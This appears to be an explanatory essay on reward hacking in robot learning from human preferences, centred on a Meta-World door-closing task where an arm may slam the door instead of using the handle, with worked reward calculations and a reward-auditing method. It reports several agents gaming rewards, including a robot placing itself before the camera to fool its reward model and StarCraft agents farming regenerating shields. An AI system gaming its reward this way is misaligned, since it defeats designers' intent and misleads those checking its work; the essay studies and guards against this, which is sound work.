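# Reward hacking through unintended shortcuts in tasks learned from human preferences

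## How a robot learns a task from human choices, and what reward hacking means

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more of it. Reward hacking happens when the program scores highly on the training reward without doing what its designer wanted. It can happen whether an engineer writes the reward by hand or a second program learns it from people, who watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. Training a robot on a reward learned this way is called preference-based reinforcement learning.

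A simulated robot arm that has to close a door can grasp the handle and swing the door shut, as the designer intends, or it can slam into the door, which also shuts it. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) suggest in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that slamming is probably why one of the methods they tested made progress on this task. Slamming the door is a shortcut, which means behaviour that earns the reward, or passes the test for success, without doing the task in the way the designer meant.

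### The door as a learning problem

Door Close is one of 50 tasks in Meta-World, a widely used benchmark built around a simulated Sawyer robot arm. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) describes the task as closing a door with a revolving joint, with the door's position varying at random. At each discrete time step, the program receives a state, which here is a list of 39 numbers. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) list these numbers in *Meta-World+*: three coordinates for the end of the arm, one number for how open the gripper is, seven for the position and orientation of an object, seven for a second object (zeros if there is none), the same eighteen numbers from the previous step, and three coordinates for the goal. Hejna and Sadigh blanked out the goal coordinates, so the robot could learn where the door should end up only through the reward.

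The program answers each state with an action of four numbers. Three of them move the end of the arm and the fourth works the gripper. The simulator then computes the next state. A run of such steps from a starting position to a fixed limit is an episode, and the rule that picks the next action from the current state is the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over the episode,

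$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value. This already matters for the door. If the reward depends only on whether the door is closed, an arm that shuts it sooner collects more, and slamming is quick.

Nothing in this set-up requires a handle. The state includes the gripper's opening and the object's position, so a reward could depend on a grasp, but only if someone builds that in. McLean and colleagues list door-close among the tasks that involve applying force to an object, separately from those that require grasping. A hard push is therefore a fairly natural way to close the door, by the benchmark's own description.

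### Why people compare clips instead of writing the reward

Hejna and Sadigh explain the trouble with written rewards using the related task of opening a door. The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which is positive only once the door is open. An arm moving at random almost never opens the door, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The alternative is a dense reward, which changes at every step and combines several quantities (the door's angle, the hand's distance from the handle) into one number. The program then has much more to learn from, but there are many ways for the designer to combine the quantities incorrectly.

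Meta-World's history shows that writing reward functions is hard even for specialists working on a simulator they built. The designers based its first set of rewards on a single reward for picking up and placing an object, which they adapted to other tasks by deleting steps. McLean and colleagues report that, for some tasks, optimising the adapted reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote 50 mostly separate functions with a maximum value of 10. One of their aims was to make these "minimally opinionated", meaning that no motion should result from the reward alone rather than from the success criterion, the benchmark's separate test of whether an attempt succeeded. They met this aim only partly, since the new rewards still carry information about key moments such as whether the gripper holds an object. The aim also conflicts with specifying how the robot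 should perform a task, because a reward that specifies less about motion is less able to distinguish a grasp from a slam.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, but this is awkward when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person could also score each clip, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also work for behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot perform. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) still gives much the same reason for using comparisons, which is that ranking behaviours is often easier than demonstrating an ideal one.

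A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues made learning from human choices practical by training a reward model, a learned function that gives each step a score, on a modest number of choices and letting it score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions. With 700 human choices per task, the method came close to ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which it is far from obvious how to write a reward, from 900 choices collected in under an hour.

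### The training loop

Hejna and Sadigh's baseline on the door was *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which builds on the 2017 design and aims to get more out of each human answer. Before the feedback loop starts, PEBBLE trains the policy without human feedback. A new policy moves at random, so clips of it give a person little to judge. PEBBLE therefore rewards it for novelty, giving each state a higher reward the further it lies from its near neighbours among the states already visited. Hejna and Sadigh left this phase out because they found that it helped little on manipulation tasks.

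1. The policy acts in the simulator. The program stores every step, together with the reward model's current score for it, in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. At regular intervals the program draws pairs of segments from memory. A segment is a short clip of states and actions, 10 steps long in PEBBLE's Meta-World experiments and 25 in the Door Close study. The program can draw pairs at random, or favour the pairs whose outcome the reward model is least sure of.
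3. A person watches both clips, about a second of video each, and picks one or calls it a tie.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the choices so far. PEBBLE's reward model is a set of three small neural networks.
5. The program goes back through the whole replay buffer and rescores every stored step with the updated reward model.
6. The policy trains on the rescored memory, and the loop returns to the first step.

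PEBBLE's new step was rescoring. Christiano and colleagues had used training algorithms that discard old experience, because scores from an outdated reward model would mislead the policy. This was safe but wasted data. PEBBLE keeps the old experience and replaces the scores, and in a test on a four-legged walking robot this step alone improved performance markedly. When the reward model is corrected, rescoring immediately corrects the score of every slam in memory, but it spreads the model's mistakes just as widely.

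### From a choice to a number

A person's answer is a single choice, and the policy needs a score for every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Add up the reward model's scores over each segment. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 0 is then

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)},$$

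where σ stands for a segment and r̂(s, a) for the learned reward of taking action a in state s. Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) gives 0.88. The model expects a person to choose the higher-scoring clip 88 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

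Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities agree with what people chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,\right],$$

with y = (0, 1) if the person chose segment 1, (1, 0) if segment 0, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the clip with total 3 adds a loss of −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and the scores barely move. A person who picks the other clip adds −log 0.12, about 2.13, and the fit pushes the two totals towards each other and then past.

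This formula uses only the difference between the clips' totals, so a choice ranks one clip above another without showing that either is good. If a person compares a slam with an arm that misses the door altogether, they rightly choose the slam. No choice ranks grasping above slamming unless a grasp appears in some other pair.

The formula also uses only each segment's total reward. A total of 3 may come from one decisive step or from small amounts spread over the whole segment, and the person's choice fits both equally well. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods mainly for this reason, since they fit the reward model on whole segments but then use it to score single steps. Its own method also uses segments to update the policy. It follows research suggesting that people judge a clip less by its total reward than by how it compares with the best available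 behaviour.

Others have dropped the reward model. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model as the early approach and notes that more recent methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. PEBBLE is still in use, though, and the method in *Residual Reward Models* mainly builds on it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a loop that needs people present during early exploration may expose them, or the hardware, to unsafe behaviour. That is a good reason to start in a simulator, where most of the experiments behind these methods took place.

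### Scripted teachers

Many of those experiments used a scripted teacher instead of a person. This program adds up a known reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. In PEBBLE's Meta-World experiments, the limit ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons per task, far more than a person would be willing to make. A scripted teacher answers instantly, and because the known reward defines the right answer, researchers can measure exactly how well the policy did.

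Real people make mistakes and judge inconsistently. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) imitates this with several scripted teachers: one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives more weight to the end of the clip, and others skip poor pairs or declare ties. PEBBLE learned efficiently when the labels were correct but often did badly when some were wrong.

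However, these scripted teachers choose between clips using only the written reward plus noise, so if that reward scores a slam as highly as a grasp, their choices can't reliably steer the robot away from the shortcut. People can apply criteria that the reward lacks. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot called Ant, they asked human raters to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the human choices produced a clearly better policy than the scripted ones. A good result with a scripted teacher is therefore evidence that a method can recover a known reward, but only weak evidence that the robot will do the task as a person would want.

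### What counts as reward hacking

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and most later work starts from their definition. In reward hacking, the objective as the designer wrote it can be maximized in an easy way that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and shuts off its vision. They distinguished this from negative side effects, as when a robot breaks a vase while doing its job because the reward didn't account for vases. Slamming a door looks like a side effect if the concern is damage to the door, but it is reward hacking if the task was to use the handle, because the robot skipped the task.

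*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the reward function wrongly gives a high reward to bad behaviour, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The door example involves only gaming, because the arm touches nothing except the door.

These definitions rest on the designer's intent, which is hard to put into a theorem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) replaced intent with a second reward function, the true reward, for which the proxy stands in during training. The pair of functions is hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

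In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of plan can raise its score while leaving the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

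In the door example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 whenever the door ends up closed, and the true reward is 1 only if the arm used the handle. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that slamming always closes the door and grasping the handle closes it nine times in ten. Slamming then earns 1.0 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, while grasping earns 0.9 under both, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If grasping also worked every time, the two policies would tie under the proxy and would no longer make the pair hackable under the definition. But nothing in training would favour the handle, so the robot could still learn to slam the door even though the proxy doesn't rank slamming higher. It would settle on whichever behaviour it found first, which is probably slamming.

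The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small change in visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other, and a large enough set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

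Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the corrected condition for this, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

Hackability is less worrying for someone training a robot than it may seem. The term describes a pair of reward functions, and a given training run may never come near the policies that the two rank differently. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

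Later definitions are based on the outcome of training instead. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. This can be checked for a single robot if someone can state the true reward and choose a sensible base policy. In the door example, most of the difficulty is in stating the true reward.

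### Where a shortcut gets in

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces proxy rewards to two origins, hand-crafted objectives and inference from human feedback. For rewards learned from feedback, it is useful to distinguish two sources of error, because people can give misleading labels and a reward model can learn the wrong objective even from good ones.

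The oldest route to reward hacking is through a hand-written reward. PEBBLE reports that a simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward got top scores by walking on one leg, and that 200 human choices were enough to avoid this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who divide errors in written rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In the door task, a misweighting error could be giving too much weight to the door's angle relative to the hand's contact with the handle. An ontological error could be treating any closed door as properly closed, and a scope error could be measuring only the last moment of the episode. Learning from choices does not prevent these errors if a scripted teacher makes the choices, because the labels are then based on the written reward.

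A robot can learn a shortcut from people's labels when the clips don't show what matters. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that tricked the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Anyone watching through that camera would have had trouble telling the pose from a grasp. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large joint forces from their robotics tasks because a human supervisor cannot see such forces directly. A rater also can't directly see how hard an arm hits a door. Or the rater may only want the door closed, in which case the label is accurate and the designer's instructions were at fault.

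The least visible route to reward hacking is the way the reward model generalises. Even if every label is right, the model can score behaviour wrongly when no clip covered it. Christiano and colleagues produced this failure in the video game Pong by collecting comparisons only at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that were not in the early clips, and there the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that rewards learned from human feedback help avoid the most obvious specification errors but can still produce reward hacking, even in simple environments.

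A slammed door looks the same whatever led the robot to learn that shortcut. Identifying the cause requires the written reward, the labels and the reward model's scores for both the slam and the grasp, and a success rate includes none of these.

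## The Door Close case

The slammed door comes from a small experiment with a single human labeller. Hejna and Sadigh's method trains the reward model on earlier tasks before the robot starts the new one. They tested whether it could learn from few enough comparisons for one person to supply them all, with PEBBLE as the baseline. Most of their results come from scripted teachers, and the human experiment takes up one subsection and some appendix material.

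### The experiment

The labeller, an expert who already knew preference-based reinforcement learning and the benchmarks, worked through four tasks in a fixed order: moving a point to a goal, reaching for a target with a simple arm, Window Close (in which the Sawyer arm slides a window shut), and Door Close. For each task, the expert trained four policies at once on one computer, two with PEBBLE and two with Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method.

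Each policy had a fixed budget of comparisons, 64 on Window Close and 100 on Door Close. The Door Close comparisons came in sessions of ten, with 10,000 steps of practice between sessions, so the human input ended after roughly 100,000 steps, or 200 episodes of 500 steps. The policies then kept training with the reward model unchanged. For the four Door Close policies, the expert compared about 400 pairs of clips in about an hour. That hour includes the robots' practice time, so the expert spent at most nine seconds on the average pair. The 256 pairs on Window Close took about 45 minutes.

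The expert saw every other frame of each clip. The program chose the first half of the pairs at random. The expert could skip a pair that was too hard to judge, but a skip still counted as a comparison, so each policy was probably based on slightly fewer than 100 actual choices.

PEBBLE could not solve Window Close at all, but it made what Hejna and Sadigh call "non-trivial progress" on Door Close. They explain in one sentence that this is "likely" because slamming the arm into the door is enough to solve the task, whereas their own pre-trained reward model encourages the robot to grasp the handle before closing the door. In a list of limitations, they also cite Door Close as a case where pre-training kept the reward model too close to what it had learned on earlier tasks. The two remarks are consistent, since a reward model that favours grasping the handle would be a hindrance on a task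 that doesn't require it. But a pre-trained model can also suit a new task badly for other reasons.

### What Hejna and Sadigh measured

The slam is an inference, because Hejna and Sadigh do not report grasp counts or contact forces. For the Meta-World tasks, they report the benchmark's success rate, which for Door Close depends only on where the door ends up. For the human runs, they also report how often the expert's answers agreed with the benchmark's written reward and how often the expert skipped a question.

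Hejna and Sadigh could have checked for grasps fairly easily. The state includes the position of the hand and how open the gripper is, and PEBBLE stores every step in its replay buffer, so a short script could have picked out the episodes in which the gripper closed around the handle. Force is harder to check because the 39 numbers in the state don't include it. It would have to come from the physics engine, which calculates contacts in order to move the door. They may well have seen the arm hit the door, since they published videos of their results, but "likely" is still the right word for a claim based on watching a few policies.

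The agreement figure doesn't help here and could mislead. It scores the expert's answers against the written reward, which tends to rank a slam above a grasp, as the arithmetic below shows. If the expert had preferred a careful grasp to a quick slam, the figure would have counted that answer as an error. High agreement would suggest that the expert's choices, like the written reward, depended largely on whether the door was shut.

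The appendix includes a pair of clips from the middle of Door Close training that supports the same conclusion. In the few-shot run, the expert compared a completely closed door with an open one and chose the closed one. The PEBBLE pair from the same stage showed only a partly closed door. Hejna and Sadigh describe the procedure in some detail but mention no instruction about how the robot should close the door. If the expert simply chose the clip with the door closer to shut, as would be natural, the labels contained no information about the handle, and the reward model could not have learned that the handle mattered.

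### The written reward for Door Close

The human-trained policies never received the benchmark's own reward, but that reward determines the scripted teacher's labels and is the standard for checking the human labels. It is also the closest thing to an official statement of the task.

Meta-World has two sets of rewards. According to the benchmark's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, results on environments whose names end in "v2" use the second set. Hejna and Sadigh worked with the v2 benchmark, so the second set applies to their results.

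In that set, the Door Close reward has two parts while the door is still open. One grows as the door gets closer to its target position, and the other grows as the hand gets closer to that same target. Once the door is within 0.05 m of the target, a flat reward of 10 per step replaces both. A separate, slightly looser criterion counts an attempt as successful if the door is within 0.08 m of the target, so a door that stops 6 cm short counts as a success but doesn't earn the full reward.

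No part of the reward depends on grasping. The hand term measures the distance from the hand to the place where the door should end up, not to the handle, so an arm that pushes anywhere on the door and follows it through will finish near that place. The reward also doesn't penalize hitting the door hard.

Both parts rely on a tolerance function, which turns a distance into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 while the distance is inside an allowed range, and outside the range it falls at a rate set by a length called the margin. The formula first printed for Meta-World seems to contain a misprint. *Residual Reward Models* gives a version that works out properly. If a is the distance beyond the allowed range, divided by the margin, then

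$$S(a) = \frac{1}{1 + 9a^2}.$$

At a = 1 this gives exactly 0.1, the value Meta-World fixes for a distance of one margin. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, from the robot simulator ManiSkill, adapts the function from the same DeepMind control library and also uses 0.1 by default. But its default curve is bell-shaped and simplifies to 0.1 raised to the power a². The two curves agree at the edge of the range and at one margin, but differ in between. Half a margin out, Meta-World's curve gives 0.31 and ManiSkill's gives 0.56.

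*Residual Reward Models* describes the first curve as Meta-World's default, but a task can use a different one. For the door task, the choice of curve affects only the reward the robot gets before the door is closed. After that, the robot gets a flat 10 under either curve, which makes up most of the reward in a successful episode.

### Why the handle is missing

McLean and colleagues describe how the designers built the second set of rewards, and several of their choices made a handle term unlikely.

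The designers wrote each reward as a collection of soft conditions ("the object is near the goal", "the hand is near the object"), each scored up to 1. When a standard learning algorithm failed on a task, they could add conditions until it succeeded. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark that algorithms can learn from, but it gave the designers a reason to add conditions only when the algorithm failed. Closing a door by pushing it is easy, so training on that task would probably never have shown the need for a condition about the handle.

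They also required that the reward depend only on the present state. The pick-and-place reward behind the first set depended on earlier steps too, since its program recorded when the gripper had closed on the object and used that record later. Without such a record, a reward can give credit for a grasp only while the grasp lasts. Suppose one arm slams the door and withdraws, while another closes it by the handle, lets go and withdraws to the same spot. From then on, the two states are identical, so the reward must score them equally.

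The designers could still have rewarded reaching for the handle during the approach, as they did for the opposite task, Door Open. The Door Open reward, which *Residual Reward Models* prints in full, gives up to 2 points for having the hand and gripper ready at the handle and up to 8 for how far the door has opened. Getting a hand to the handle is a useful first step in opening a door towards yourself, because you need something to pull on, but closing a door doesn't require it.

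### A slam and a grasp over 500 steps

Some invented but plausible numbers show how the written reward treats the two behaviours. An episode lasts 500 steps. Suppose the robot earns an average of 3 per step while the door is still open, and 10 per step once it is shut. If the door shuts at step k, the total for the episode is

$$3k + 10(500 - k) = 5000 - 7k.$$

A slam that shuts the door at step 20 earns 60 points before the door shuts and 4,800 afterwards, for a total of 4,860. A careful grasp that shuts it at step 100 earns 300 and then 4,000, for a total of 4,300. The slam scores 560 points more, about 13%, because the grasp takes 80 steps longer and each extra step reduces the total by 7 points.

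The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 3. If both behaviours earn the same average per step on the way, the quicker one earns more in total whenever that average is below 10. If only the careful grasp earned more during its approach, it would need to average 8.6 per step over its first 100 steps to catch up. That is hard while the door is still open, since both parts of the reward are small when the door and hand are far from the target.

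A slammed door might bounce open. Each step it then stays open lowers the slam's score by about 7 points, so the door would have to stay open for 80 more steps before the slam lost its lead.

Discounting makes the gap much wider because it gives more weight to earlier rewards, and the slam shuts the door 80 steps sooner. The learning algorithm in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. With the same numbers, the discounted total is about 866 for the slam and 550 for the grasp, so the slam's advantage grows from 13% to 58%.

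The reward here favours speed, and it favours force only because force shuts a door quickly. A gentle push that closes the door at step 20 earns the same 4,860, and so would grasping the handle and closing the door in 20 steps. But a policy that has to find the handle, line up the gripper and close the gripper around it will nearly always take longer, and the reward gives nothing extra for using the handle.

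The scripted teacher's preferences follow this ranking. Over 25 steps, a clip in which a slam shuts the door at step 20 scores 110, with 60 from before the door shuts and 50 from after. A clip of a hand moving carefully towards the handle scores 75, so the teacher prefers the slam. If both clips begin after the door has shut, each scores 250 and the teacher rates them equally, regardless of what happened earlier.

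The calculation applies less directly to the human runs, because those policies trained on a reward model fitted to the expert's choices. That model scores each step between −1 and 1. If the expert mostly preferred shut doors to open ones, the model probably learned to score a shut door highly at every step, so a policy that shuts the door early would again collect more reward. This guess is reasonable, but readers can't check it from the paper because Hejna and Sadigh don't report the model's scores for a slam and a grasp.

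### The comparison with Window Close

The case for slamming leans on a contrast: PEBBLE failed on the window and made progress on the door. The written rewards for the two tasks do differ in a way that suits the explanation. The Door Close reward adds its two parts together, while the Window Close reward combines the window's position with the hand's closeness to the handle by a kind of multiplication. McLean and colleagues name the operation as the Hamacher product. For two scores x and y, it is

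$$\frac{xy}{x + y - xy}.$$

*Residual Reward Models* gives the reward for the matching task, Window Open, as ten times this product, and Window Close follows the same pattern. Suppose the arm knocks the window shut and then draws back until it is one margin away from the handle. The window scores 1 and the hand scores 0.1, so the robot earns 1 per step. It would earn 10 with its hand on the handle. Once the door is shut, the robot earns 10 per step wherever its hand is. Over the 480 steps after a slam, the robot would therefore earn 480 points in the window task and 4,800 in the door task.

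Multiplying the terms of a reward stops a robot from making up for one missing condition with more of another. *Residual Reward Models* gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward multiplies posture by speed, so that once it has fallen over, it earns nothing however fast it slides along the ground. The window reward still doesn't require a grasp, so a hand that pushes the handle along and stays beside it earns the full reward with the gripper open.

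However, this difference cannot explain the human result, because the expert's policies were not trained on either written reward. The success criteria also don't involve the hand in either task. The explanation must lie in the tasks themselves or in how the experiment was run, and the two tasks differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | Window Close | Door Close |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per policy | 64 | 100 |
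| Place in the expert's order of work | third | fourth |
| Time until the last answer | about 45 minutes | about 1 hour |
| How the object moves | slides along a track | turns on a hinge |
| Success criterion | within 0.05 m of the target | within 0.08 m of the target |
| PEBBLE with human labels | failed | made some progress |

PEBBLE had 100 comparisons on the door, up from 64 on the window. That increase may not matter much for a method that normally needs thousands, but nobody has shown that it doesn't. The expert had also just spent 45 minutes labelling window clips and may have become better at it. The door's success criterion allows a larger error than the window's. Each method had only two runs per task, so one lucky run would be half of the evidence.

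The physics probably matters most. A door is a broad panel that swings when pushed, so an arm that bumps into it will sometimes close it part of the way. The expert can then choose between clips that visibly differ, and the reward model starts to learn. A window moves only along its track, so an arm that bumps into it from the wrong side doesn't move it. This account is close to Hejna and Sadigh's, but it requires only that the robot can close the door by pushing, so it would also hold if PEBBLE's policies had nudged the door shut.

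With scripted teachers, both tasks had the same budget of 200 comparisons, in sessions of eight, with five runs per method. The tasks therefore still differed in physics but no longer in labels. Hejna and Sadigh say that PEBBLE could not learn a meaningful policy on the reduced budget in these experiments, but their remark covers six tasks at once and may not be true of each. If it is true of Door Close, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that slamming is trivial, since a robot that found the shortcut with 100 human answers should have found it with 200 error-free ones.

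A better test would keep the door and the labels the same and change only whether pushing works, for instance by adding a latch that opens with the handle. If PEBBLE's progress disappeared, the explanation would be well supported. Simulated doors that open only with the handle already exist. *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model writes reward functions, includes door tasks for a pair of robot hands. According to the task descriptions, some of these doors can't be opened by pushing alone and a hand must catch the handle, while another needs only a push. The success tests for both kinds are simple thresholds on a distance between door handles, so when the robot does use the handle, it's because the door won't move otherwise.

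### Whether slamming counts as reward hacking

Whether the slam counts as reward hacking depends on the objective used to judge it. One candidate is the benchmark's written reward, which studies with scripted teachers treat as the true objective. By that standard, slamming is a good policy, and with the numbers above it is better than grasping. It is also not a hack under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because the true reward rises when the robot switches from grasping to slamming. A researcher who saw the robot slam the door could fairly report that training had worked.

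Slamming the door also meets the success criterion, simply because the door is then within 0.08 m of its target. The criterion gives no extra credit for speed, so a slam and a grasp count equally. Requiring use of the handle would have gone against the designers' aim of "minimally opinionated" rewards. Hejna and Sadigh write that slamming can trivially *solve* the task.

The remaining standard is the designer's intention, which the usual definition of reward hacking relies on, but it is unclear whose intention counts here. The people who built Meta-World left no sign that they wanted the handle used for closing, and its current maintainers group the task with those that apply force. Hejna and Sadigh say their reward model encourages grasping first, which suggests that they consider it the proper way, but they never state it as a requirement.

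*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) assumes that the robot uses the door handle. It divides Meta-World tasks into stages, each with a short description and a test for when the stage ends. The first stage of Door Close is described as "a robot arm grabbing the door handle". Its test is whether a closeness score named "in_place" has reached 1, and the next stage's test is whether the door is within 0.08 m of its target. Neither test checks the gripper or refers to the handle, so a robot that never touched the handle could pass the second test, and possibly the first, despite the description. By contrast, the first stage of Drawer Open, which has a similar description, ends when an error measure for the gripper is small enough.

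A slam that earns full reward is reward hacking in the ordinary sense if the designer means what that description says, but someone who only wants the door shut could see nothing wrong with it.

The experiment is weak evidence that any of this took place. Hejna and Sadigh don't report whether the PEBBLE policies scored highly on their learned reward, and "non-trivial progress" suggests that the policies were still some way from mastering the task. They also don't report a count of slams, and nothing indicates that the expert wanted a grasp. Door Close is better described as a task whose reward and success test both allow an obvious shortcut. It becomes reward hacking when someone who wants the robot to use the handle trains it on that reward, or on human choices based only on whether the door is shut.

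## Stating what the task requires, in outcome and in manner

Anyone training a robot to close a door should first write down the end state they want, the manner they require, and whether the reward and the success criterion depend on each. For a designer who wants the robot to use the handle gently, the entries for Door Close would be:

| Requirement | Effect on the written reward | Effect on the success criterion |
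|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 10 per step within 0.05 m of the target | success within 0.08 m |
| Handle in the gripper while the door moves | none | none |
| No hard impact | none | none |
| Door moves slowly | lowers the total, because the door shuts later | none |

A reward for success alone would leave the robot just as free to slam the door. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes such a reward as universal in one family of methods for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a short completion scores no better than a long one. *PolicyTrim* adds a reward for using fewer steps. That makes sense for a slow robot, but in the door task it would probably make slamming the higher-scoring option again.

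### When manner matters

The standard textbooks advise against rewarding manner at all, advice that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) summarises as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A rule about method can be wrong in situations the designer didn't foresee. A driving reward that penalises lane changes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the 19 driving papers reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded method in this way, and none of the eight examined in detail separated these hints about method from the true objective.

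This advice helps with the door because the designer has to say why the handle matters. A slam may chip the paint, wear out the arm or frighten someone in the next room. These are also outcomes, and the designer can measure them more directly than by checking for a grasp. The robot may instead be practising for doors with latches, in which case the handle matters in itself. Or the designer may just have pictured a person closing a door.

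One way to tell whether the task requires using the handle is to imagine the robot closing the door gently with its elbow, without damaging anything. If the designer would still object, the handle is required. Otherwise, the designer wanted the door closed gently and should accept the elbow as a good solution. If slamming the door would also do no harm, as in a simulation of a robot nobody plans to build, then slamming it is a good solution too.

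Unexpected methods can also be better than the expected ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how the Go program AlphaGo, on its 37th move in a 2016 game, broke a convention that players learn as children, and how the move helped it win. Nobody calls this reward hacking, because winning was the whole objective. Requiring a particular manner can also limit a robot's performance. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) points out that rewarding a robot for walking like a human may rule out faster gaits.

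### Auditing a written reward

Once the requirements are on paper, the designer can check a reward against them before any training:

1. List every term in the reward, what it measures and the most it can add per step.
2. For each term, imagine the cheapest behaviour that maximises it while ignoring the rest of the task. Check whether the robot can collect the same reward repeatedly.
3. Add up the total return over a whole episode for each of these behaviours and for the intended one. If a cheap behaviour scores higher, the reward needs changing.

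The list of requirements can be long. *HANDFUL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to push one block while holding another, uses a weighted sum of eight terms. Two of them concern manner. One penalizes joint velocity, and the other penalizes touching the held block with the pushing fingers.

The second step identifies rewards for progress that the robot can undo. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the video game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. A reward for every centimetre the door moves towards its frame would have the same flaw if reopening the door carried no penalty, since the robot could keep opening and closing it.

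The third step is the calculation that showed the slam scoring higher than the grasp on Door Close. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* did the same for nine published driving rewards, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. The paper also suggests a version for use after training, which involves taking a recorded episode with some unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

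With more than two behaviours to compare, a single number helps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking by total reward:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

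Suppose the designer ranks four behaviors from best to worst: a careful grasp, a gentle push, a slam, and an arm that never reaches the door. Using invented timings, the slam earns 4,860 under the written reward, the gentle push, which shuts the door at step 55, earns 4,615, the grasp earns 4,300, and the miss earns 500. The two rankings agree on the three pairs that include the miss and disagree on the other three, so the coefficient is 0.

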